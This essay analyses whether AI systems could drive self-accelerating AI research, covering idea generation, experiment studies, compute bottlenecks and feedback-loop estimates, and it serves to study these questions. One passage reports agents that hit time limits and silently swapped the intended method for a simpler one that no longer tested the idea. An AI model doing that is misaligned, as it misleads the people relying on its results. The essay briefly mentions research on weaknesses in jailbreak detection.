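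The team repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and the result was not much better. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. It used a real dataset instead of artificial ones but still contributed nothing new. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's help with frontier AI research. In earlier trials, Opus 4.8 had done worse with its reasoning switched off, so stronger reasoning seems to help.

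Neither question required an idea as far-reaching as attention. The results are therefore quite strong evidence that these models, working alone for a week, would not have developed a new paradigm from an idea into a convincing result. They are weaker evidence about whether the models could come up with the idea, since a system could propose a valuable concept and leave people to develop it.

### How new ideas disappear during the work

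New ideas can also fail at the experimental stage. In an earlier experiment, described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas by combining pairs of published papers, and Claude models to write and run the code. Four ideas reached that stage, and three failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as first authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper showed that an existing technique for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards has serious limits. The human reviewer thought its originality lay mainly in this negative result.

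One of the failed projects was supposed to combine a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, with a planning method that searches through possible actions. The new part was to train both together, so that mistakes in planning would improve the predictions. Training was so slow that the agent reached its time limits after 1% of the steps. It then rewrote the program to use a simpler, well-known method, which was easier to run but no longer tested the idea.

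Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. They also found that the models kept returning to software and data formats that were common in their training data, even when the instructions named others. Both tendencies work against new abstractions in particular, because an agent is most likely to replace the least familiar part of a project. The models date from 2025, however, and newer ones complete much longer programming tasks. Some of the drift was a response to code that didn't work, and that kind should become rarer as agents get better at fixing code.

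### Ideas that look new before anyone tries them

Proposing ideas seems easier for language models than developing them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from experts in natural language processing with ideas from an AI agent. More than 100 researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

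According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament.

A high novelty rating might only mean that an idea is unusual, so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI agent and 19 from people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing where each idea came from. All scores in the table are out of 10.

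| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas went from being ahead to slightly behind, although with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. Even their novelty score fell by a point. Reviewers of the finished work considered the experiments and the comparisons with existing methods, which the first reviewers could only guess at.

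The study used an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the ideas of newer systems. It also covered only ideas that one person could carry out in three months, which would exclude many candidates for a new paradigm. Its finding about evaluation is more likely to apply to newer systems. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards. If experts can't pick the best ideas by reading them, AI systems that generate thousands of ideas won't help much unless someone can test many of them.

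A reliable automatic judge would change this, because developers could use it to score open-ended research and train models on those scores with reinforcement learning, as they do with mathematics problems. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues identified many of the same flaws as the human experts, but they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, we also can't tell whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which reviews by language models focused on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than experts' reviews did. Training on such a judge could produce careful papers with few new ideas.

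### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers more favourable evidence about research judgement. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

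These figures don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Suppose a person and a model each choose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will then have chosen well in 80% of the cases where the person made a mistake. A model that won only 64% of such comparisons could therefore still be weaker than the person. Anthropic itself warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

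The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that models are quickly getting better at choosing the next experiment, although a Claude model judged the suggestions and might have favoured those like its own. The test covers small decisions within a project that a person had already chosen. Deciding that translation networks should stop compressing each sentence into a single summary was a much bigger step.

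Claims of larger contributions have tended to look overstated when examined. In their first weeks using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff credited it with major research contributions of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the contributions seemed to be real, but smaller or of a different kind than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

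Anthropic also questions how much such leaps matter. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect fast progress from systems that never form a new abstraction. But it doesn't support the argument that new abstractions could overcome diminishing returns, which concerns what happens when that kind of progress slows down. Anthropic says that getting past a stall might take a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. It suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. AI systems were once weak at explaining jokes too, but explaining a joke takes much less time to practise and check than starting a research programme.

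### What the mathematics results show about concepts

Mathematics suits AI systems because a proof needs no trial runs, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. AI systems produced some of their most striking results in 2026 in mathematics, but those results differ in how much they show about whether AI systems can form new concepts.

FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. The people who wrote the problems already know the answers to most of them, so existing mathematics is enough to solve those. Even a perfect score would mainly show great skill with known concepts. A system could invent a new concept along the way, but the score depends only on whether the final answers are correct.

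The Erdős problems, a large set of questions that Erdős posed, are a better test because many of them have no known solution to copy. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke worked on some of them with GPT-5 Pro. In remarks quoted by Trehan and Chopra, they say that models can suggest plausible proof strategies but are often "overly confident in the power of existing methods". They attribute this to the literature, which rarely discusses why an obvious strategy fails. Mathematicians learn from failed attempts where known methods stop working and a new one is needed, so someone who has read only successful proofs has much less reason to look for a new method.

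The same gap exists in AI research, where failed experiments often go unpublished, but it may not last. Agents keep detailed logs of everything they try. If a company trained its next model on those logs, the model would have a record of failed experiments that no human researcher has had. GPT-5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models may already have less of this weakness.

The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 are harder to judge. Many come with proofs that a computer can check. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the original conjecture. Proofs without a formal version need ordinary expert review. As of early October, no independent group appears to have assessed the whole batch.

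We can't tell from the number of manuscripts whether any of them contains a new abstraction. Hundreds of results could come from applying known techniques with unusual persistence, or from one powerful new method that fits many problems. We could find out by seeing whether mathematicians start using a definition or lemma from these papers on problems the papers don't cover, but they have not had time to do so. For now, the batch is strong evidence that AI systems can produce new theorems, but we don't yet know whether new concepts are also within their abilities.

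The AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks this distinction matters more than any score. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes his view that language models can pick the best explanation from a known set, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts that a language model could probably have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks the hard part was arriving at them. However, the line between known and new explanations is hard to draw. Einstein also used existing mathematics and criticisms of Newton, so a strict enough standard for novelty would exclude his work too.

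### Models trained only on the past

A more concrete approach is to train a model only on data from before a certain date and see whether it can make a discovery that people made later. We already know that these discoveries have reach and that others adopted them, so we only need to check for novelty.

AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on books and newspapers from before 1900 to test whether it could work out quantum mechanics. The training text came to about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a third of the 66 billion that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight would call for. A failure by a model this small, trained on too little text, would be almost no evidence about frontier systems.

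Making the model much bigger is difficult because the supply of old text is limited. By the same rule, a model with a trillion weights would need about 900 times as much text as Hla used, probably more than anyone has digitised from before 1900. A historical model may therefore always be far weaker than the systems whose abilities it is supposed to reveal.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. For example, a scanned book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with a cut-off in that year, and a test for leaks. Its developers collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability the model assigned to a description of each event and its date. The probability should be lower for events after the cut-off, and it was, but it began to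 fall slightly before the cut-off. An average over many events also can't rule out that a single leaked page explains a particular discovery.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows that rising surprise is ambiguous. It describes a model of classical Chinese trained on texts up to 1840, which its developers tested on later year-by-year histories. Surprise rose after the cut-off, but it also rose for other models of older text whose training material did not stop at 1840. Both models' developers were mainly checking that the cut-offs worked, and did not ask the models for discoveries made after them.

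The person asking can also leak part of the answer. Someone who shows a model trained on text up to 1900 a few puzzling measurements and asks what they have in common has already done part of Einstein's or Planck's work, because physicists at the time had to decide which of many oddities were important. A fair test would give the model the whole scientific literature of the period and let it choose which oddities to pursue. As of October 2026, no historical model appears to have reached a major concept from after its training cutoff under conditions like these.

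ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has explored a way around the leaks. Its researchers make up hidden rules and fictitious measuring instruments, and a model has to design experiments to uncover the rules. Because the rules are new, no training text can contain them, and frontier models can take the test. The test is a good way to check whether a model can investigate something unfamiliar. But the researchers have to write the rules using concepts they already have, so a model could uncover every rule without forming a new concept.

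### Whether more agents would help

If AI systems can form new abstractions, but only rarely, a company might try to compensate by running many more of them. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that this would help little, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the previous one.

Liang starts with a person who uses AI agents for a task made up of E decisions. A fraction ν (nu) of them are novel, which means that the agent can't predict what the person wants. In simplified form, the person's effort is:

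human effort = (ν + c) × E

Here c is the effort per decision that goes into checking the work, correcting errors and dividing up the task. If ν is 0.3 and c is 0.1, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 400 units of effort, and one with 2,000 takes 800. A better agent lowers ν and c, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang admits that this proportionality is built into the assumptions.

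Liang estimates the effect of adding agents with Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from doing part of a task in parallel. If 10% of a project has to happen in sequence and N agents can share the rest, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/N), which stays below 10 however many agents there are. Liang thinks work on new architectures and training paradigms is almost entirely novel, so extra agents would hardly speed it up.

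The step from "novel" to "serial" is the weak point because it needs a separate assumption that insights must come one after another. The formula for human effort counts the amount of novel work and doesn't require a particular order. In Liang's own model of organisations, several people divide this work between them and finish sooner.

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, which limits how much parallel search can speed up research. The transformer needed attention and residual connections, so nobody could have designed it before those existed. But many agents can look for the next insight at once, which can save a great deal of time. Suppose a new paradigm requires five insights in sequence, and one agent has a 1% chance per week of finding the next. Working alone, it would take 500 weeks on average, or almost ten years. A hundred independent agents that share each discovery immediately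 would have a 63% chance per week and need about eight weeks. A thousand would need about five weeks, and adding more could not shorten this because each attempt takes a week.

This calculation assumes that the agents generate ideas independently, but copies of one model may not. In the experiment on research ideas, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated for a topic were distinct. If a hundred agents were equally repetitive, they would be equivalent to about five independent ones, and finding the five insights would take about two years. If none of the copies could find a particular insight, adding more copies would not help.

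Someone also has to recognize when an agent has succeeded, which is easy when there is a score. Anthropic gave a group of agents the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the score. Even so, it is good evidence that parallel agents can produce useful ideas when they know what counts as progress. Without a score, agents might produce the right idea early and discard it because nobody recognized it.

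Faster thinking avoids some of these difficulties. Liang agrees that a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of sequential thinking in less than four days, even if insight is completely serial. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

If the argument fails, Liang expects the reason to be systems that learn while they work. Suppose the chance that a decision is novel is inversely proportional to the number of decisions the system has made so far. A task with 1,000 decisions would then contain only about 7.5 novel ones, and a task twice as long about 8.2. Current agents can take notes during a project, but they don't change their weights. Liang thinks this kind of learning would require an architectural breakthrough, so people, or AI systems that can't yet learn this way, would have to develop the first system that can.

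## Compute, data and hardware as limits on testing new ideas

An AI system that thought of a better architecture would still have to show that it works. Premise 4 of the escape argument is that researchers and AI systems can test and adopt new approaches with the compute and data available. Thinking takes fewer resources as AI systems improve, but a large training run still occupies thousands of chips for months. The time and compute needed for testing could therefore limit progress even if good ideas were plentiful.

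### Why a better design can lose in small tests

Suppose the removable part of an old design's error is 0.5 × C^(−0.05), where C is again measured in multiples of a reference run, and the removable part of a new design's error is 0.55 × C^(−0.06). The new design's removable error is 10% higher at the reference run but falls faster, and the two are equal when C reaches about 14,000. If the reference run costs $100, the new design has the lower error only in single runs that cost more than about $1.4 million.

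Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that algorithms that suit GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, so a company that keeps enlarging its models may have to discard some of what it learned from smaller ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, presented research by his team at the University of Chicago suggesting that, roughly speaking, the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

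New paradigms take especially large amounts of compute to evaluate. Researchers have spent years tuning settings for the transformer, and a small change to it can reuse them. A new architecture needs its own settings, so comparing it fairly takes many runs at each model size.

### How much companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion as that year's share of a research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

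The exact share is uncertain. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price give a training cost of anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

The split is similar at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, according to IPO filings analyzed in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so not all of it paid for testing ideas. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the operations performed than of spending, because chips often sit idle between experiments or after one fails.

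At OpenAI, the other $4.5 billion would have paid for 900 trials at $5 million each, or 1% of the cost of the final runs. An AI system that proposed thousands of plausible architectures could not have tested them all, even in trials that small.

### The ceiling that fixed compute sets

How much extra researchers can achieve with a fixed stock of chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

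Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two are interchangeable. When ρ is below zero and only one input grows, the other becomes a bottleneck.

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and both inputs at 1, output is 1. If ρ is negative and labour then grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ).

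| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Tom Davidson reviews this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with one for American manufacturing at about −0.4. If the same value held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed it up only about sixfold.

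The ceiling limits research output, and ideas still get harder to find as algorithms improve. In the Jones equation with λ at 1, β at 0.5, ρ at −0.2 and unlimited AI labour, algorithmic efficiency initially grows 32 times as fast as before, but its growth rate halves with every fourfold gain. Progress therefore slows from the start and returns to its old pace after a gain of about a thousandfold. Whitfill and Wu conclude more generally that if ρ is below zero, progress on fixed compute can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

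The formula treats both inputs alike, so low values of ρ also limit how much extra compute can help. At −0.4, unlimited compute with a fixed staff would speed up research only sixfold. That is hard to reconcile with companies buying more and more compute per employee and still wanting more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though part of that compute serves customers.

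This objection is much weaker if the scarce input is experiments on models close in size to the largest ones. Companies have made their biggest training runs larger as their stock of chips has grown, so they may not be able to run more of these experiments than they could ten years ago.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the trade-off from what AI companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. In slightly different notation, they fitted:

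ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here w is the wage, p is the price of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if it is above 1. The data were 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The first version of the model used compute as the input and gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. The other version used the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

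The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became far cheaper, and companies bought much more of it. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew so much, and companies paid the higher price instead of shifting spending to staff.

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, one dollar of research compute for every three of training compute, and applied it to every company and year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. They warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. The higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. Adding training compute to the regression also reversed the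 result, though it should have made no difference if compute alone were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research many times with different plausible parameters and got a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of runs. But the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly excludes shortages of compute for experiments and training. The 49% is therefore best read as an estimate that assumes testing is no obstacle.

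### Cheaper, smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories tell us much about AI research. They typically come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. They also count workers without measuring ability. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. If that guess is roughly right, a ceiling of six for unlimited superhuman labour is far too low.

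He also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at a given level of capability, so the same chips can run more of them. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable. A company with enough research compute for nine full-size runs still has enough for nine after efficiency doubles. It gains only if tests at the old level of capability remain informative about newer models.

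Davidson thinks smaller experiments can also drive algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the extreme view that progress depends on those experiments alone. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew throughout that decade.

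A fixed stock would at least make testing simpler in one way, because the largest possible run would stop growing. A new architecture would then only have to outperform existing ones at a size the company could already run.

Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs, but small measurement errors can greatly change the prediction. In the earlier example, the new design is 10% behind at the reference size, 7.5% behind at 10 times that size and 5% behind at 100 times. A team that plots the shrinking gap can predict the crossover after spending about $11,000 on each design instead of $1.4 million. If the first and last gaps could each be off by one percentage point, however, the predicted crossover could lie anywhere between about 1,700 and two million times the reference compute. Repeating the runs would narrow this range but add to the cost.

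Whitfill and Wu model the ability to extrapolate from small experiments as a multiplier. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, a company can in effect run a thousand times as many frontier experiments. However large the multiplier is, it doesn't change whether progress accelerates if it stays fixed. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

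AI systems could also choose and manage experiments better. If a team stops the 90% of runs that look worst after a tenth of their planned length, the average run uses 19% of its planned compute, so the team can test about five times as many ideas. Like other savings of this kind, this one is limited, because every run must use some compute before it can be stopped. Stopping runs early is also a particular risk for new paradigms, because it would discard a design that starts behind but improves faster.

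Finally, Davidson notes that AI can progress by several routes, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck. Improving the software around a model, for instance, takes few large experiments. This is a strong reply to the claim that compute will stop AI progress in general. It gives less support to the argument that self-improving AI can escape diminishing returns by discovering new architectures, because these are among the improvements most likely to need large tests.

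Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration but might well slow the later ones. He very tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Algorithms that only work with more training compute

A successful test might still bring little benefit if the new algorithm needs a bigger training run than the company can afford. This is what happens in the extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

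C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a company's training compute (T) is 100 and the quality of its algorithms (A) is 50, which gives a capability of 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling A again to 200 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If it then doubles T to 200 as well, capability rises to 40,000.

Forecasters usually assume that capability is A × T. But nobody could tell the two models apart using data from a period in which A stayed below T, because in both, better algorithms would seem to raise capability in proportion. The difference would appear only when compute stopped growing, and self-sustaining acceleration has to continue under that condition. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depended on scale, which makes this more than a theoretical worry, although it doesn't show that the real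 limit is anywhere near as sharp.

Cunningham and colleagues also argue for their more hopeful reading, in which past algorithms favoured large scale because compute was growing. If algorithms improved independently of compute, we might expect to know of architectures that would lead to superintelligence if we had enough chips. We don't, perhaps because researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that nobody could run, and no way to test them. University laboratories, which have less compute, already do some work on methods that make better use of small training runs.

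This argument is plausible, but it concerns where researchers looked and is weak evidence of what they would have found elsewhere. University laboratories have for years had an incentive to save compute, yet the transformer came from Google. A useful test would be whether groups with nearly constant compute have kept improving at a steady rate.

### Data for a paradigm that does not exist yet

New approaches may also need data that nobody has collected. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of neural-network research in 2012, used a type of design from the 1980s. The design's advantage became clear only after researchers had assembled more than a million labelled photographs. A system that learns from video or from its own actions might face a similar wait today.

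Cunningham and colleagues expect existing methods to gain less from further filtering of pretraining text than from the material for later training, such as reinforcement learning environments, which contain tasks and a way of scoring attempts. Companies can make more of these environments as needed, and AI systems could help design them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study which argues that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a data shortage would matter less as algorithms improve.

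These replies work best where a computer can check the answers quickly. If each attempt at a task takes a day, a thousand successive rounds of learning take almost three years, no matter how many attempts run in parallel. An approach meant to learn from long projects or laboratory work would be slow to test for this reason alone.

### Designs that suit the chips

AlexNet also needed the right hardware. It ran on two graphics processors, chips built for video games that happened to be good at the arithmetic in neural networks. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this kind of luck "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of the same name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

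Transformers suit today's chips well. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which keeps thousands of small processing units busy. An LSTM has to process the words one at a time. Chip makers have since added features that speed up transformers in particular, so a new architecture has to compete with transformers on hardware partly designed for them.

A new architecture that needs fewer operations can still take longer to train if it is poorly suited to the chips it runs on. If it needed only a fifth as many operations as a transformer but used chips at 3% of their peak speed instead of 30%, training would take twice as long on the same chips. Current methods also differ in efficiency. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of peak speed, and that reinforcement learning runs at a lower rate because the model spends much of its time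 generating text.

Better code is the most likely remedy. Engineers have spent years writing fast kernels for transformers, and few people will do the same for an unproven design. AlphaEvolve has already sped up kernels at Google, so AI systems might let researchers test unfamiliar architectures more fairly and for much less money. But code can't parallelize steps that an architecture requires to run in sequence, and designing a new chip and getting it into production usually takes years.

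Automated searches can worsen the bias against designs that run slowly on current chips. Karpathy's autoresearch project trained each network for about five minutes, so a design that learned more per operation but ran slowly on the chip would have looked like a failure. Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring designs on operations used as well as time.

### Losses inside organisations

Even with suitable chips and data, a company has to decide which ideas deserve a large test. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, thinks this and other sources of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI systems are becoming central to AI development but doubts that the self-improvement loop can keep running without losing efficiency.

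Narrow goals are one limit on automated research. An agent can lower a single error score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He recalls similar excitement about automated architecture searches when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, and says they never changed his job.

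Coordination is another limit. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300. Lambert expects AI systems that direct other agents to soon have the same problem, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

The last source of friction is the politics of resources. Lambert estimates that the local improvements agents now make cost under $1 million a day. OpenAI spent nearly $14 million a day on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch's figures. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give billions of dollars of compute to AI systems working entirely alone, so people will keep deciding which large bets to make. He regards this friction as small on its own, but it affects new paradigms more than kernels or settings, because a new paradigm eventually needs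 one of those bets.

Lambert writes from experience and offers no measurements of these losses. Improvements that make experiments cheaper could also reduce some of them. For example, if an agent could predict the results of large runs from small ones, managers who trusted its predictions might approve more unusual designs. Lambert expects AI systems to move from writing kernels to running minor experiments and helping to choose architectures. He is more doubtful that thousands of agents, or a smaller number of more inventive ones, could then find the next paradigm.

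## Whether each discovery speeds up the next

Premise 5 of the escape argument is that each discovery speeds up the next enough to keep the process going. A company could find, test and adopt a much better architecture and still wait longer for the next one. Economists have broken this premise down into quantities that AI companies could measure. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

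### The loop condition

Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the links of this loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency comes back around the loop as a further rise of more than 1%, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. The condition is:

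r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Here r is the return to research, and research effort combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and experimental compute.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Across past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

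With these values, the condition becomes 1 × 6.5 × x > 1, where x is the proportional rise in research effort for each point on the index. So x has to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. That puts the strength of the whole loop at about 0.56.

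Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, effort rises by a factor of 1.48. With r at 1, effort would have to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, so progress slows. If λ is also 1, the growth rate falls by about a quarter with each doubling of efficiency. If each point raised effort by 20% instead, effort would rise by a factor of 2.3, and the growth rate would go up by about 14%.

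### How far to trust the calibration

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The value of 6.5 roughly matches observed progress. If training compute grows 4.5-fold each year and algorithms improve threefold, it implies a gain of about 17 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the blog forecastingaifutures, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on the company's own version of the index. But this comparison tests only the combined effect of compute and algorithms. If the best algorithms need ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, better algorithms would add fewer points when compute is fixed.

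The result is more sensitive to r. The highest published estimate, that algorithms improve tenfold a year, makes r 2.1. The threshold then drops from about 15% to under 8% a point, and the loop's strength rises to 1.18. But r would be lower if research effort has grown faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. For lack of data, they effectively left out the compute that runs AI systems for research. If that compute made up 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, including it would lower r from 1 to about 0.86.

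The 9% figure depends on what employees believe about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that earlier studies had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

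Measures of output are hard to interpret too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that researchers therefore became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. If productivity doubled over 16 points, the gain would average only about 4% per point.

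Researchers' time is also only one input to research. If labour contributes about a third, as the share of salaries in training costs suggests, quadrupling labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

| Assumptions | r | Rise in research effort per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Labour contributes a third of research effort | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
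| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
| Both changes | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |

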